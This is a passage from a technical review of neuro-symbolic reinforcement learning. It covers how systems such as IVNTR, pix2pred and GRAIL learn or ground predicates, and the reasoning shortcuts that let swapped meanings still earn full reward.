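| IVNTR with the new selection of derived predicates | 90.0% | 96.0% |
| pix2pred with correct predicates supplied | 33.3% | 18.0% |
| pix2pred with correct predicates and some correct labels | 73.3% | 87.3% |
| GPT-4o planning directly from the image | 4.0% | 14.7% |

Pix2pred usually failed even with the right predicates. Correcting some of its labels more than doubled its success on both tasks. One remaining error was confusing an object inside the box with one that the box was blocking. Labeling images correctly was therefore a large part of the problem, separate from thinking of the right predicates.

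This is a harsh test of pix2pred. Athalye and colleagues supplied HandEmpty in their own cleaning task, so their system did not have to invent it. Each task had only five held-out scenes, and newer vision-language models may make fewer mistakes than GPT-4o.

Trained networks make mistakes too, especially on scenes unlike the demonstrations. With new objects and backgrounds, UniPred's networks reached 97% accuracy for InBox and 88% for HandEmpty, but only after the researchers added many altered copies of the training images. If errors were independent, a robot that checked HandEmpty six times would get every answer right only 46% of the time (0.88⁶). UniPred rechecks the atoms after every action and can replan, which helps it recover from some errors. On the physical robot, most of its remaining failures came from misjudged atoms.

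### What people still supply, and learning from reward

In all five main systems, people supply the object types, the skills and the predicates that describe goals. The table lists what else each system receives.

| System | Other predicates | Experience | Models and tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silver and colleagues | none | 50–200 demonstrations | exact model of how actions change the state |
| IVNTR | predicates that never change during a task | 500–2,000 demonstrations | exact model of how actions change the state |
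| UniPred | predicates that never change during a task | 20–500 demonstrations | language model; for images, an object detector and DINOv3 |
| VisualPredicator | none | 5–20 training tasks, no demonstrations | vision-language model, object features |
| pix2pred | sometimes a few, such as HandEmpty | fewer than 15 demonstrations | vision-language model, object descriptions |

None of the five systems learns its predicates from reward alone, and the obstacles differ between systems. Silver and colleagues' criterion needs nearly optimal demonstrations. A reward-learning agent could use its own successful episodes, but early ones tend to take more actions than necessary. If the agent took ten actions when six would have been enough, the criterion's formula would give the correct six-action plan a probability of 10⁻²⁰.

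IVNTR's training labels seem easier to transfer because they require only the states before and after each action, which any agent can record without reward. However, each action must have a regular effect. In Getout, the game with the key and the door, moving right gives the player the key on one step but leaves has_key unchanged on most others. If the guess is that moving right makes has_key true (+1), the network has to return "false" before every step to the right and "true" after it, so two such steps in a row require both values for the state between them. If the guess is that no action changes has_key (0), a network that always returns "false" fits perfectly. The method would work better with a skill such as "fetch the key", like the options that experts designed for H2RL. UniPred trains its networks in the same way and has the same limitation.

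VisualPredicator comes closest to reinforcement learning, because its robot learns from its own attempts. A signal that the robot has reached the goal resembles a reward at the end of an episode. But the planner must also be given the atoms that make up the goal in advance, and a game score doesn't contain that information.

Pix2pred needs demonstrations to propose predicates, but an agent that learns from rewards could use Pix2pred's method of judging whether a predicate is true in a given state. Speed would be a problem, because at one second per judgement, labelling a million game states one after another would take more than 11 days. The agent would also learn from any wrong labels.

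## Learning what a named predicate means

IVNTR learns predicates such as P2_1 first, and people work out afterwards what they mean. In GRAIL, which Shindo and colleagues built on top of BlendRL, a predicate such as left_of_ladder has a name and a place in the rules before training starts, and the agent uses reward to learn when the predicate is true. GRAIL is meant to replace the separate code that "left of" needs in Kangaroo, Seaquest and Skiing.

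Rößler (2025), in *Learning Relational Concepts in Neuro-Symbolic Reinforcement Learning*, developed the method for Kangaroo and Seaquest, and this master's thesis contains many details that the later paper omits. In Kangaroo, where the player has to climb to the kangaroo's child at the top of the screen, the logic policy has three short rules. One of them is:

```
right_ladder() :- left_of_ladder(player, Ladder).
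```

The other two rules, left_ladder and up_ladder, make the player go left if it is right of a ladder and climb if it is on one. Each rule's body has a single atom, so the logic policy's actions depend entirely on when left_of_ladder, right_of_ladder and on_ladder are true.

### A small network for each relation

GRAIL's valuation function for a spatial predicate is a neural network with two inputs, the horizontal and vertical offsets between the player and the object:

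Δx = (x₁ − x₂)/W and Δy = (y₁ − y₂)/H

Here W and H are the width and height of the screen, which are 160 and 210 pixels in Kangaroo. If the player is at (40, 100) and a ladder is at (120, 100), the inputs are −0.5 and 0. A network with two hidden layers, of 64 and 32 units, and a final sigmoid turns these inputs into a truth value between 0 and 1. It has 2,305 trainable parameters, while a single layer of the neural policy has more than 1.6 million.

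Because the network receives offsets instead of positions, its output is the same wherever the pair is on the screen, and what it learns about one ladder applies to all of them. The network has only two inputs, so people can draw the whole function as a heatmap by moving the player across the screen and colouring each position by its truth value.

The price is that the network, like EXPIL's ranges, has no information about how fast or in which direction an object is moving.

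### The language model's first attempt

Reward gives only indirect evidence about what "left of" should mean, so GRAIL adds a second source. For each spatial predicate, a language model writes a *proxy function*, a piece of Python code that gives a rough version of the relation. The researchers used GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic. In the code that Shindo and colleagues print for left_of_ladder, the player counts as left of the ladder if

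Δx < 0 and |Δy| ≤ 8,

with the vertical offset measured in screen points. The second condition is a crude test for being on the same floor.

The prompts for these functions are quite specific, although Shindo and colleagues describe the functions as generic. Rößler prints the template, which includes the sizes of the screen, the player and the other objects, the rules for moving and climbing, and the purpose of each predicate, such as "go right to reach the ladder" for left_of_ladder. The proxies are therefore first attempts at game-specific functions, based on facts about the game that a person supplied.

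### Comparing the two functions on a grid

GRAIL compares the network with the proxy on a 49 × 49 grid of offsets. If the proxy returns g at a point and the network returns v, their disagreement there is the binary cross-entropy

−g ln v − (1 − g) ln(1 − v).

When the proxy returns 1, a network output of 0.9 costs 0.11 and an output of 0.1 costs 2.30. The *alignment loss* is the average over all 2,401 points and all the spatial predicates. Training minimizes the usual reinforcement-learning loss plus a share of this one:

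L = L_RL + c · (1 − a · t/T) · L_align

The coefficient c sets how strongly the proxies influence the networks, t is the current training step and T is the total number of steps. The number a, between 0 and 1, controls the *annealing*, which weakens this influence over time. With c = 0.3 and a = 1, the alignment loss has a weight of 0.3 at the start, 0.15 halfway through and 0 at the end. With a = 0, the weight stays constant throughout.

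The grid is coarse for a narrow relation. Neighbouring rows are 8.4 screen points apart in Kangaroo, so the printed code, with its limit of 8, would return "true" in only one row, at 24 of the 2,401 points. A network that returned 0.01 everywhere, even when the player is left of a ladder, would then have a loss of only 0.056. A low alignment loss is therefore weak evidence that the two functions agree where the relation holds.

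### Why training needs two stages

BlendRL trains all its components together, but GRAIL cannot easily do this because a rule's usefulness depends on what its predicates mean, and the predicates receive reward gradients only through the rules.

A rule with weight w and truth value v adds w × v to the score of its action, so the gradient for v is proportional to w, and the gradient for w is proportional to v. Suppose left_of_ladder starts out true on the wrong side of the ladder. The rule for going right then sends the player away from ladders, so training lowers the rule's weight, say from 1 to 0.05, even though the rule would be good if the predicate were correct. The network now receives only a twentieth of the earlier gradient for correcting the predicate.

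Rößler describes a similar problem between the neural policy and the logic policy. Both can choose the same actions, and the reward does not reveal which of them should have been in control. The researchers therefore split the training:

| | First stage | Second stage |
|---|---|---|
| Enemies | none | present |
| Control | logic policy alone | logic and neural policies, mixed |
| Training adjusts | networks for the action rules' predicates | neural policy and blending module |
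| Reward | only for reaching the main goal | 20 for the main goal, 1 for anything else that scores |
| Length | 10 million steps | 60 million steps |

The main goal in Kangaroo is to reach the child, and in Seaquest it is to rescue six divers. In the first stage, the rule weights stay fixed so that every rule keeps its influence while the networks learn. The second stage freezes those networks.

Shindo and colleagues write that the spatial predicates stay fixed throughout the second stage, but this can't be true of all of them. The blending module uses predicates such as close_by_enemy, which the agent could not have learned from reward in a game without enemies. According to Rößler, the second stage trains these predicates.

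### Results without enemies

The next table gives the average return in the simplified games over three training runs, with the standard deviation after "±". Scores in Skiing are negative, and closer to zero is better.

| Agent | Kangaroo | Seaquest | Skiing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural agent (PPO) | 1,045 ± 577 | 453 ± 93 | −5,492 ± 2,496 |
| Hand-written functions | 3,683 ± 29 | 983 ± 93 | not reported |
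| GPT-4o's proxies, unchanged | 1,112 ± 40 | 783 ± 63 | −5,171 ± 124 |
| Claude's proxies, unchanged | 910 ± 63 | 559 ± 46 | −5,388 ± 60 |
| Learned functions, no alignment | 1,280 ± 372 | 953 ± 14 | −5,086 ± 128 |
| GRAIL with GPT-4o | 3,540 ± 131 | 874 ± 40 | −5,253 ± 95 |
| GRAIL with Claude | 3,625 ± 36 | 981 ± 162 | −5,021 ± 22 |

GRAIL's clearest success is in Kangaroo. Neither the proxies nor learning from reward worked well alone, but together they came close to the hand-written functions. Both versions of GRAIL reached the child 2.00 times per episode, compared with 0.51 and 0.63 for the unchanged proxies.

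In the other two games, alignment made little difference or hurt performance. Learned functions without alignment scored 953 in Seaquest, so Claude's proxies added 28 points, far less than the spread between runs. With GPT-4o's proxies, GRAIL did worse than without alignment in both Seaquest and Skiing, and in Skiing it also did slightly worse than GPT-4o's unchanged proxies. Skiing has no score for hand-written functions, so the claim that GRAIL matches expert-designed predicates rests on two games.

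The baselines also differ between the thesis and the paper, although GRAIL's scores in Kangaroo and Seaquest are the same in both. For Seaquest, Rößler reports 863 for the hand-written functions and 103 for Claude's unchanged proxies, while the paper reports 983 and 559. GRAIL with Claude therefore beats the hand-written functions by about 14% in the thesis but only matches them in the paper. The paper does not explain the change.

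### What the heatmaps show

In Kangaroo, the two language models made different mistakes about "left of a ladder". GPT-4o's function covers almost the full width of a floor but little of its height. Claude's covers almost the full height but stops too close to the ladder. GRAIL's networks learned bands that follow the floors, which corrected both models' mistakes, and came to resemble the hand-written functions. The published maps come from the best of three runs. Shindo and colleagues say the other two look similar, with small differences at the edges.

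The Skiing map is more surprising because GRAIL, using Claude's proxies, learned that left_of_flag is true in a diagonal region above the flag and to its left. The skier moves down the screen and has to start turning before reaching the flag, so the region covers the positions where the skier should steer right. A person defining "left of" by hand might well not have accounted for the need to turn early.

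The skier should aim for the midpoint between two flags, but the network receives the offset to only one flag at a time. It can therefore learn where the midpoint is only if all the gates have about the same width.

Rößler found another unexpected meaning in Seaquest. The agent trained with Claude's proxies gave lower truth values to left_of_diver and higher_than_diver than to their opposites, so the submarine tended to go left or up instead of hesitating when it was between two divers. In the thesis, this agent completed the six-diver rescue 23.6 times per episode, compared with 20.5 for the agent using hand-written functions.

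Rößler is unsure whether the agent learned this preference because it helped or inherited low values from Claude's proxy for left_of_diver. Either way, a reader of the rules could easily mistake a lower truth value for left_of_diver for doubt about where the diver is, when here it works as a lower priority for going right. A reader would look for priorities in the rule weights, but those were fixed during this stage, so training could change the agent's preferences only through the truth values.

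### The wrong ladder

Shindo and colleagues justify the alignment loss partly by warning that an agent might swap "left" and "right". With Kangaroo's rules, a complete swap would reduce reward, because the player would walk away from every ladder. In the mistakes that did occur, which were harder to spot, the agent moved in a useful direction but connected the predicate to the wrong ladder.

In some runs, left_of_ladder and right_of_ladder were wrongly true for a ladder on a different floor. The heatmaps for on_ladder show high values on the top floor even when they plot the player's position relative to a lower ladder. The network can't identify the top floor, so it has in effect learned "on the ladder two floors above this one". Shindo and colleagues suspect that the large reward for reaching the top caused this.

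The rules make such mistakes possible because their variable stands for any ladder. When the player climbs and earns a reward, training raises the truth value of up_ladder, the soft-or of on_ladder over all three ladders. The reward contains no information about which ladder the player is on.

The soft-or gives the largest share of the gradient to the ladder with the highest truth value. With truth values of 0.50, 0.48 and 0.45 and the smoothing parameter of 0.01 used in these experiments, the first ladder receives 88% of the gradient, the second 12% and the third less than 1%. If the first ladder is the wrong one, the next update strengthens the mistake. At the start of training, the random initial weights determine which ladder has the highest truth value.

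Rößler trained three agents in Kangaroo without alignment, and none of them connected the predicates to the right ladders. All three still reached the child when they started on the upper floor, and one also did so from the middle floor. Their versions of on_ladder were useful for the last part of the route but failed elsewhere.

In Seaquest, by contrast, the agent learned most of the meanings well without alignment. Rößler suggests that the submarine's free movement and the changing number of divers give the agent more varied evidence than Kangaroo's fixed ladders do.

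The paper's rules for Kangaroo contain a second condition, same_level_ladder, that is missing from the thesis, even though the scores are identical. If ordinary code computed this condition, it would rule out ladders on other floors and so provide much of what the agent is supposed to learn. The thesis's version of the rules more easily explains the mistakes about ladders on other floors.

### Moving away from the proxies

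The researchers also tracked the alignment loss and the number of goals during training in Kangaroo, using proxies written by Claude. The alignment loss rose whenever performance did, which means the agents' predicates moved away from Claude's proxies as the agents improved.

It seems that the proxy directs the network to the correct ladder and the reward then adjusts the edges of the region. Rößler gives the same reason for weakening the alignment loss over time. Distance from the proxy is not good in itself, since agents trained without alignment could move any distance from it and did badly in this game.

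The strength of the pull, c, matters most when it stays constant. With c at 0.1 or below, the agents connected predicates to the wrong ladders. With c at 1.0, the networks copied Claude's proxies, including their faults. The best compromise was 0.3. When the researchers let the pull fade to zero, the networks no longer copied the proxies at c = 1.0, and the agents learned faster. Fading the pull makes the results less sensitive to the choice of c, although the researchers still tried four values and reported the best.

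### Return and goals in the full games

Learning good meanings for the predicates no longer guarantees that the agent plays well once the enemies and the neural policy are restored. Each cell in the next table gives the average return, then how many times per episode the agent reached the main goal.

| Agent | Kangaroo | Seaquest |
|---|---|---|
| Neural agent (PPO) | 2,589 / 0.65 | 2,216 / 0.00 |
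| BlendRL, hand-written functions | 5,925 / 3.48 | 4,706 / 0.00 |
| GRAIL with GPT-4o | 4,993 / 0.66 | 334 / 1.05 |
| GRAIL with Claude | 8,155 / 0.79 | 868 / 0.87 |

GRAIL with Claude has the highest return in Kangaroo, but BlendRL reaches the child more than four times as often. In Seaquest, only GRAIL ever rescues all six divers, but its returns are the lowest.

Results also varied widely between runs. Rößler gives standard deviations of about 4,600 for both of GRAIL's average returns in Kangaroo. The average of 0.87 rescues in Seaquest has a standard deviation of 0.98, so it may come mostly from one or two successful runs. "Full" Kangaroo is easier than the original game because the researchers removed the falling coconuts, repeated the first level and started each episode on the middle or upper floor.

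Shindo and colleagues credit the learned predicates with the rescues in Seaquest, but Rößler's analysis of the same agents gives little support for this. In both Seaquest and Kangaroo, the neural policy had more than half of the control nearly all the time. In Kangaroo, the blending rule that favors the neural policy when a monkey is close had a weight of 1.00, while the rule that favors the logic policy when nothing is around had a weight of 0.01. Rößler concludes that the logic policy contributed little to the results, and that none of the agents combined the two policies well.

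In Kangaroo, the agent learned to wait at the far right of the screen, where monkeys keep climbing down from the floor above, and to punch them for points. As a result, close_by_monkey came to include monkeys one floor up, which cannot yet reach the player. This kept the neural policy in control between punches. GRAIL is designed to adapt predicates to the reward in this way, but the change made the predicate's name misleading.

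The paper and the thesis interpret the map for close_by_enemy in Seaquest differently. Shindo and colleagues think GRAIL has sensibly widened the region, because enemies enter from both sides and move horizontally. Rößler observes that the region covers almost the whole screen, so even distant enemies activate the neural policy. The logic policy's small share of control fits Rößler's reading better. A heatmap shows what a predicate has come to mean, but people can still disagree about whether that meaning fits the predicate's name.

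### What GRAIL still takes as given

GRAIL learns the valuation functions of spatial predicates. People, language models or existing programs still supply everything else:

- the list of predicates and their names
- the action rules and blending rules, which a language model writes before training
- the objects and their positions, which a program called OCAtari reads from the game's memory
- the code for predicates that are not spatial, such as oxygen_low and full_divers
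- the facts about the game in the prompts for the proxy functions
- a version of the game without enemies, and a reward for the main goal alone

The last item may be the hardest to provide outside a simulator, because researchers often can't remove the obstacles from a street or a warehouse as they can delete the monkeys from Kangaroo.

Extending the method to other kinds of predicates would also take a lot of computation. A relation such as same_color needs attributes other than position, and a relation among three objects, such as "in between", needs two offsets, or four numbers. With 49 grid values for each number, GRAIL would have to compare the functions at 5.8 million points instead of 2,401. The proxies also require attributes that a language model can interpret, so the method can't use object detectors that describe each object with an unlabelled list of numbers.

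An anonymous referee for the journal Neurosymbolic Artificial Intelligence argued that the paper claims too much when it describes GRAIL as grounding concepts autonomously. The agent learns where on the screen left_of applies, but the supplied names, rules and proxies already determine that the predicate is about "left". The referee suggested calling this "environment-specific calibration of pre-specified predicate semantics" and recommended a major revision.

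The Seaquest result supports part of this criticism. Without any proxies, the agent still learned sensible meanings for left_of_diver and its opposite, because the rules already connected one to going right and the other to going left. The experiment without alignment removes the proxies' influence but keeps the rules, so it can't show how much an agent would learn without the rules. As a simple further test, the referee suggested shuffling the proxies, so that left_of might receive the proxy for "right of". If the agent still performed well, its performance would come mostly from the rules and the reward. Shindo and colleagues list the effect of corrupted proxies as an open question.

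## Why reward can leave a predicate's meaning undetermined

An agent such as GRAIL can in principle learn what its predicates mean from reward alone if only one meaning earns the most reward. When several meanings tie for the most, reward does not favor the intended one over the others. A *reasoning shortcut* is a grounding that differs from the intended one but still yields the correct outputs or rewards in training.

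*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin et al., 2026) illustrates this with a car that must stop if it detects a pedestrian or a red light. The rule treats the two predicates alike, so a network that labels pedestrians as red lights and red lights as pedestrians still stops the car at the right times. But if someone reuses the network in an ambulance that may cross red lights in an emergency, the ambulance would mistake a pedestrian in the road for a red light and drive on.

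An ordinary classification error raises the training loss. For example, a network that misses one pedestrian in twenty sometimes fails to stop the car, and more data usually helps. A shortcut, however, causes no wrong outputs in training, so neither the car's accuracy nor more data of the same kind reveals it, even if the data are free of errors and contain every combination of lights and pedestrians.

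### Counting the groundings that fit

Let g be the true combination of truth values in a state, α(g) the combination that the learned valuation functions return, and β the rules, which turn a combination into an action. In simplified form, Marconato and colleagues' definition makes α a shortcut if it meets three conditions:

- α(g) differs from g for at least one combination
- β(α(g)) = β(g) for every combination that occurs in training
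- the networks are able to represent α

Suppose an agent has two predicates, p and q, and one rule, "act if p and q". Of the four combinations of truth values, only "both true" leads to action, so a grounding that fits must leave that combination unchanged. It can map each of the other three combinations to any of those three without changing what the agent does, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 groundings. One is intended, and the other 26 are shortcuts. One shortcut makes both predicates false whenever the agent should not act, so p and q have the same meaning.

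More actions reduce the number:

| Rules | Combinations that share an action | Groundings that fit |
|---|---|---|
| act if p and q | 1 and 3 | 1 × 27 = 27 |
| also, a second action if p and not q | 1, 1 and 2 | 1 × 1 × 4 = 4 |
| also, a third action if q and not p | 1, 1, 1 and 1 | 1 |

In general, M combinations that share an action contribute a factor of Mᴹ. So if the networks can learn any grounding, the predicates' meanings are identifiable only when every combination leads to a different action. Since k predicates have 2ᵏ combinations and an Atari game offers at most 18 actions, the meanings of at most four predicates could be identified.

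Training also has to include every combination of truth values for p and q. Suppose p is never true without q during training. Even with all three actions, a grounding could then map the missing combination to any of the four, so the number of possible groundings rises from 1 to 4. These groundings differ only in a situation the agent has not met.

Restricting the networks' inputs can help more than adding actions. The count of 27 assumes that each network receives enough of the state to work out both p and q. If one network instead receives only what is relevant to p, and the other only what is relevant to q, each can compute its predicate, compute the predicate's negation, always return true, or always return false. This gives 4 × 4 = 16 groundings, and only the intended one fits the single rule. Both networks must return true when both predicates are true, and if the network for p also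 returned true when p is false, the agent would act when only q holds.

Some rules remain ambiguous even when the predicates have separate inputs. For the rule "act if exactly one of p and q is true", Marconato and colleagues show that separate inputs reduce the number of shortcuts from 15 to 1. The remaining shortcut reverses the truth values of both predicates.

All these counts rest on the assumption that training reveals the correct action in every state, as it does with labelled examples. Reward provides less information. If walking and then jumping gets the player to the key as fast as jumping and then walking, a grounding that leads to the first order earns the same reward as one that leads to the second. The counts are therefore lower limits for an agent that learns from reward.

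### Could an agent swap "left" and "right"?

Under GRAIL's fixed rules for Kangaroo, "left" and "right" lead to different actions, so an agent that swaps their meanings loses reward. Pedestrians and red lights are interchangeable only because both lead to stopping.

The swap does not reduce reward if the rules can change with it. Suppose the candidates also include "go right if the player is right of the ladder" and "go left if the player is left of the ladder". An agent with swapped meanings and high weights on these two rules takes the same action in every state as an agent with the intended meanings and the original rules. Both agents earn the same reward, so which one training produces depends on the random initial weights.

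Marconato and colleagues call such a combination of wrong meanings, wrong rules or both a *joint reasoning shortcut*. If n predicates can swap places in the rules, the agent can assign their names in n! ways, each with its own matching set of rules, so five predicates give 120 ways. If the rules can also contain "not", the agent can reverse the meaning of any predicate, which gives 120 × 2⁵ = 3,840 versions of the same policy.

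A person can easily repair a pure swap by labelling a few states, seeing that the names are reversed and switching them. But renaming cannot separate two meanings that the network has merged. GRAIL avoids joint shortcuts by fixing the rule weights while its networks learn the meanings. NUDGE learns its rules, so it would be vulnerable to joint shortcuts if someone replaced its hand-written valuation functions with freely trained networks.

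### When a predicate absorbs the policy

Marconato and colleagues' definition leaves out a harder problem, which fixed rules do not prevent. In the rule "go right if p", for example, the designer intends p to mean "the key is on the right", but the network for p receives the whole state. It can therefore learn to return "true" in exactly those states where going right brings the most reward, given enemies, doors and anything else that matters. The agent then plays well, but its rule amounts to "go right if going right brings the most reward". Every good policy fits that description, so the rule gives a reader no information about this agent's policy in particular.

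Adding more rules does not determine a predicate's meaning if each action has its own predicate. With the rules "go left if p₁", "go right if p₂" and "jump if p₃", three unconstrained networks that compute the predicates can reproduce any choice of action in any state. The policy is still written as logical rules, but the networks alone determine which action it takes.

Counting shortcuts does not reveal the problem. "Go right if p" has one predicate, whose two truth values lead to different actions, so the count is 1. But the count relies on the assumption that the intended predicates contain everything needed to choose the correct output. "The key is on the right" is not enough to choose correctly, because going right is a mistake when an enemy is in the way. The intended meaning therefore yields less reward than the unintended one, whereas in a shortcut both yield the same reward. Longer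 training can widen the mismatch between the predicate and its name.

Restricting the inputs of p limits the meanings it can take. Suppose that a state has three yes-or-no features: whether the key is on the right, whether an enemy is near and whether the door is open. There are 8 states and 2⁸ = 256 possible meanings for p. If the network receives only the key's side, 2² = 4 remain: "the key is on the right", "the key is on the left", "always" and "never". Training on reward can easily select the first if going towards the key usually increases reward. GRAIL similarly gives its networks only the offset between two objects.

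Even then, the other features affect the meaning through their average effect. Write z for the inputs that the network receives, and Q(s, a) for the return that the agent can expect after taking action a in state s. Reward favours making p true wherever

E[Q(s, right) − Q(s, other) | z] > 0,

that is, wherever going right is better on average over the states that look the same to the network. Suppose that the key is a short way to the right. In 80% of such states the path is clear and going right gains 1, and in the other 20% an enemy is in the way and going right loses 3. The average is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, so p should be true. If a collision costs 5 instead, the average is −0.2 and p should be false, although the key is still on the right.

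Using a predicate in several rules also limits what it can come to mean. If p appears in both a rule for walking and a rule for throwing something at a target, a meaning that suits only walking will cause bad throws.

### Learning symbols from a description of the task

In *Neural Reward Machines*, Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco (2024) studied shortcuts in agents that learn from reward. They gave the agent a logical description of its task instead of rules for choosing actions. In one task, set in a small grid world inspired by Minecraft, the agent must visit a pickaxe, a lava cell and a door in any order. The description uses five symbols: pickaxe, gem, door, lava and empty cell. Each works like a predicate about the agent's location, and exactly one is true at a time.

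The agent needs a memory for this task, because an image of the grid shows where it is but not where it has been. A *reward machine* provides one. It is a set of states that record progress, with a reward for each state and a table of which symbol leads from one state to another. The three-item task needs eight machine states, one for each set of items that the agent may have visited. Ordinary reward machines also require a function that recognises the items. A Neural Reward Machine learns this function, called the *grounder*, as follows:

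1. The grounder turns the current observation into a probability for each symbol.
2. The machine updates the probability that it is in each of its states, using qₜ = Σᵢ pₜ[i] (qₜ₋₁ Mᵢ). Here pₜ[i] is the probability of symbol i, Mᵢ is the table of transitions for that symbol, and qₜ is the list of state probabilities.
3. The machine predicts the reward from qₜ.
4. Training adjusts the grounder so that the predicted rewards match the rewards that the agent received.

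For example, the grounder may give "pickaxe" a probability of 0.7 and "empty cell" 0.3 on the first step. The machine is then in the state "pickaxe visited" with probability 0.7 and still in its starting state with probability 0.3. If the agent receives the reward for making progress, training raises the probability the grounder gives to "pickaxe". The policy is an ordinary neural network that receives qₜ along with the observation.

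If the only reward came at the end, a failed episode would give the grounder no information, and a successful one would show only that the last observation was one of the three items. Umili and colleagues therefore made the reward depend on how many steps the machine is from its goal, which produces four reward levels for the eight states. But visiting the pickaxe first brings the same reward as visiting the door first, so the grounder can still swap the two.

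### Shortcuts that no data can remove

Umili and colleagues call a shortcut *unremovable* if it gives the correct rewards for every possible sequence of symbols. Such a shortcut follows from the task description alone, so collecting more data cannot remove it. With five symbols, there are 5⁵ = 3,125 ways to map each symbol to one of the five. Checking each map is difficult because sequences can be of any length.

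Their algorithm starts with all the maps and all sequences of length one. It discards every map that changes the machine's rewards on any sequence, then lengthens the sequences by one symbol and tests again. It stops lengthening a sequence once the original and the replaced version have both reached states the machine can never leave. It also skips any symbol that would leave both versions in their current states. When no sequence can be lengthened further, the algorithm returns the remaining maps.

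This took an average of 0.6 seconds on the easier group of tasks, compared with 434.6 seconds for checking every map in full. The third column of the next table gives the number of maps the algorithm found, including the intended one. The last column, derived from the task descriptions, gives the number of these maps that assign the correct meaning to every item named in the task.

| Task | Items named | Maps that fit | All named items correct |
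|---|---|---|---|
| visit a and b | 2 | 54 | 27 |
| visit a, b and c | 3 | 24 | 4 |
| visit a, then b | 2 | 27 | 27 |
| visit a, then b; also visit c | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| visit a and b; avoid c | 3 | 8 | 4 |
| visit a and b; avoid c and d | 4 | 8 | 1 |
| visit a, then b; avoid c | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| visit a, then b; avoid c and d | 4 | 4 | 1 |

For "visit a and b", the grounder can keep or swap a and b, and it can map each of the other three symbols to any of those three, so there are 2 × 27 = 54 maps. Fixing the order of the visits rules out the swap and leaves 27. Umili and colleagues observe that harder tasks have fewer shortcuts, but a low total can be misleading. "Visit a, then b; avoid c and d" has only four maps, but three of them confuse c and d.

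Marconato and colleagues point out that such swaps do not hurt an agent with only one task. If it must reach a pickaxe and a gem in either order, it can call each by the other's name and still succeed. But the swap can make it fail at a new task, such as fetching the pickaxe first.

Umili and colleagues gave the agent either its coordinates or an image of the grid, and trained it five times on each task. They compared it with an agent that used a recurrent neural network, which has a memory but no task description, and with an agent that had a reward machine with the true symbols. The new agent's rewards were close to those of the agent with the true symbols and generally well above those of the agent with the recurrent network.

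The paper reports rewards but not how often the grounder identified the items correctly, and a grounder can earn high rewards with the names swapped. The items also stayed in the same places throughout training. A grounder that receives only coordinates cannot learn what a pickaxe looks like, so it learns which cell to call "pickaxe", and that label becomes wrong if the item moves. The count of 3,125 maps leaves out this kind of mistake because it includes only cases where one symbol replaces another.

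### Learning the task description as well

*Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines* (Dewidar and Umili, 2025) also removes the task description. The agent learns the machine's transitions, the machine's rewards and the grounder together from the rewards it receives. A temperature setting pushes the probabilities towards 0 or 1, so the learned machine resembles an ordinary one with definite transitions. On the same kinds of task, the agent generally earned more reward than an agent with a recurrent network, and the difference was largest when the task included items to avoid.

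Dewidar and Umili describe the method as far more explainable than a recurrent network, because the machine is small and finite. But the symbols no longer have names, and exchanging two of them, along with their transition tables, changes none of the predictions. With five symbols and five machine states, including a fixed starting state, there are 5! × 4! = 2,880 equivalent versions of the same machine. This is the same problem as the left-right swap, but in a system where all the rules can change.

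The researchers supplied the true number of symbols, five, and tried machines with 5 and 30 states. Both sizes earned almost the same reward, so reward did not determine even how many stages the task has. The paper does not test what the learned symbols mean.

### One grounder for thousands of tasks

*Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization* (Pannacci, Fanti and colleagues, 2026) kept the task descriptions and increased their number to 10,000. The tasks are written in linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for statements such as "reach the egg, then the door, and never touch lava". All the tasks share one grounder, and the items change places every episode.

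With several tasks, a grounding must fit all of them at once. For example, 27 maps of the five symbols a to e fit the task "visit a, then b". Adding the task "visit c, then d" leaves only the intended map. The first task fixes a and b, the second fixes c and d, and mapping e to any other symbol would break one of the tasks. Pannacci and colleagues therefore did not need graded rewards. Their agent receives 1 for completing a task, −1 for making it impossible and 0 otherwise.

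The next table compares average returns with those of two baselines: an agent that has the true grounder, and the only earlier method for the same problem. The best possible return is 1.

| Tasks | Learned grounder | True grounder | Earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, sequences of items | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.951 |
| Grid, longer sequences than in training | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.430 |
| Grid, sequences with an item to avoid | 0.990 | 0.992 | 0.031 |
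| Grid, longer sequences with an item to avoid | 0.767 | 0.745 | −0.016 |
| Continuous world, sequences of zones | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.903 |
| Continuous world, sequences with a zone to avoid | −0.008 | 0.002 | −0.012 |

Pannacci and colleagues also measured the grounder's accuracy directly. In the grid world, it converged within a million frames, 5% of a training run. In the continuous world, it passed 95% even on the avoidance tasks, which every agent failed, including the one with the true grounder. Learning the right meanings therefore doesn't guarantee good play, and an agent can play well with the names swapped.

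The method assumes that exactly one symbol is true at a time, and in these experiments every symbol describes the agent's location. But in a logic policy, several predicates are often true at once. For example, an agent can have the key while an enemy is close. Pannacci and colleagues note that one could treat each combination of predicates as a separate symbol, but ten predicates would then need 1,024 symbols.

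### What the remedies cost

Labels are the most direct remedy. In the example with one rule and 27 groundings, labeling one of the three combinations in which the agent does not act leaves 9 groundings, and labeling two leaves 3. In the worst case, people must label examples of every combination, all 1,024 for ten predicates. Separate inputs reduce the work, because a label for one predicate then applies whatever values the others have. Marconato and colleagues report that labels removed all shortcuts in three families of benchmark tasks but not in a driving dataset.

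People need fewer labels if they train several networks and label only the cases on which the networks disagree. In practice, 5 to 10 networks are enough to show which meanings are uncertain, though networks that agree may all have learned the same shortcut. In a game, the easiest way to get labels is to write code that reads the answer from the game's memory. But code that can label every state is already a hand-written valuation function, so the designer would have saved no work.

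Training on more tasks requires no labels for the predicates, but someone has to write the tasks and provide a reward for each. The tasks also have to distinguish between the predicates. Marconato and colleagues give an example in which a network has to read handwritten digits and learns only from the sums of two pairs, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. They state that also training on the products, 20 and 6, leaves only the correct reading. This is wrong because a network that reads 4 as 5 and 5 as 4 gets the same sum and product. A task that depends on the order of the digits, such as saying whether the first is larger, rules out this swap.

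Restricted inputs require no labels and can remove many shortcuts at once, but the designer must know in advance what each predicate's meaning depends on. The agent also needs a way to separate the objects in an image, and Marconato and colleagues warn that object detectors can introduce their own errors.

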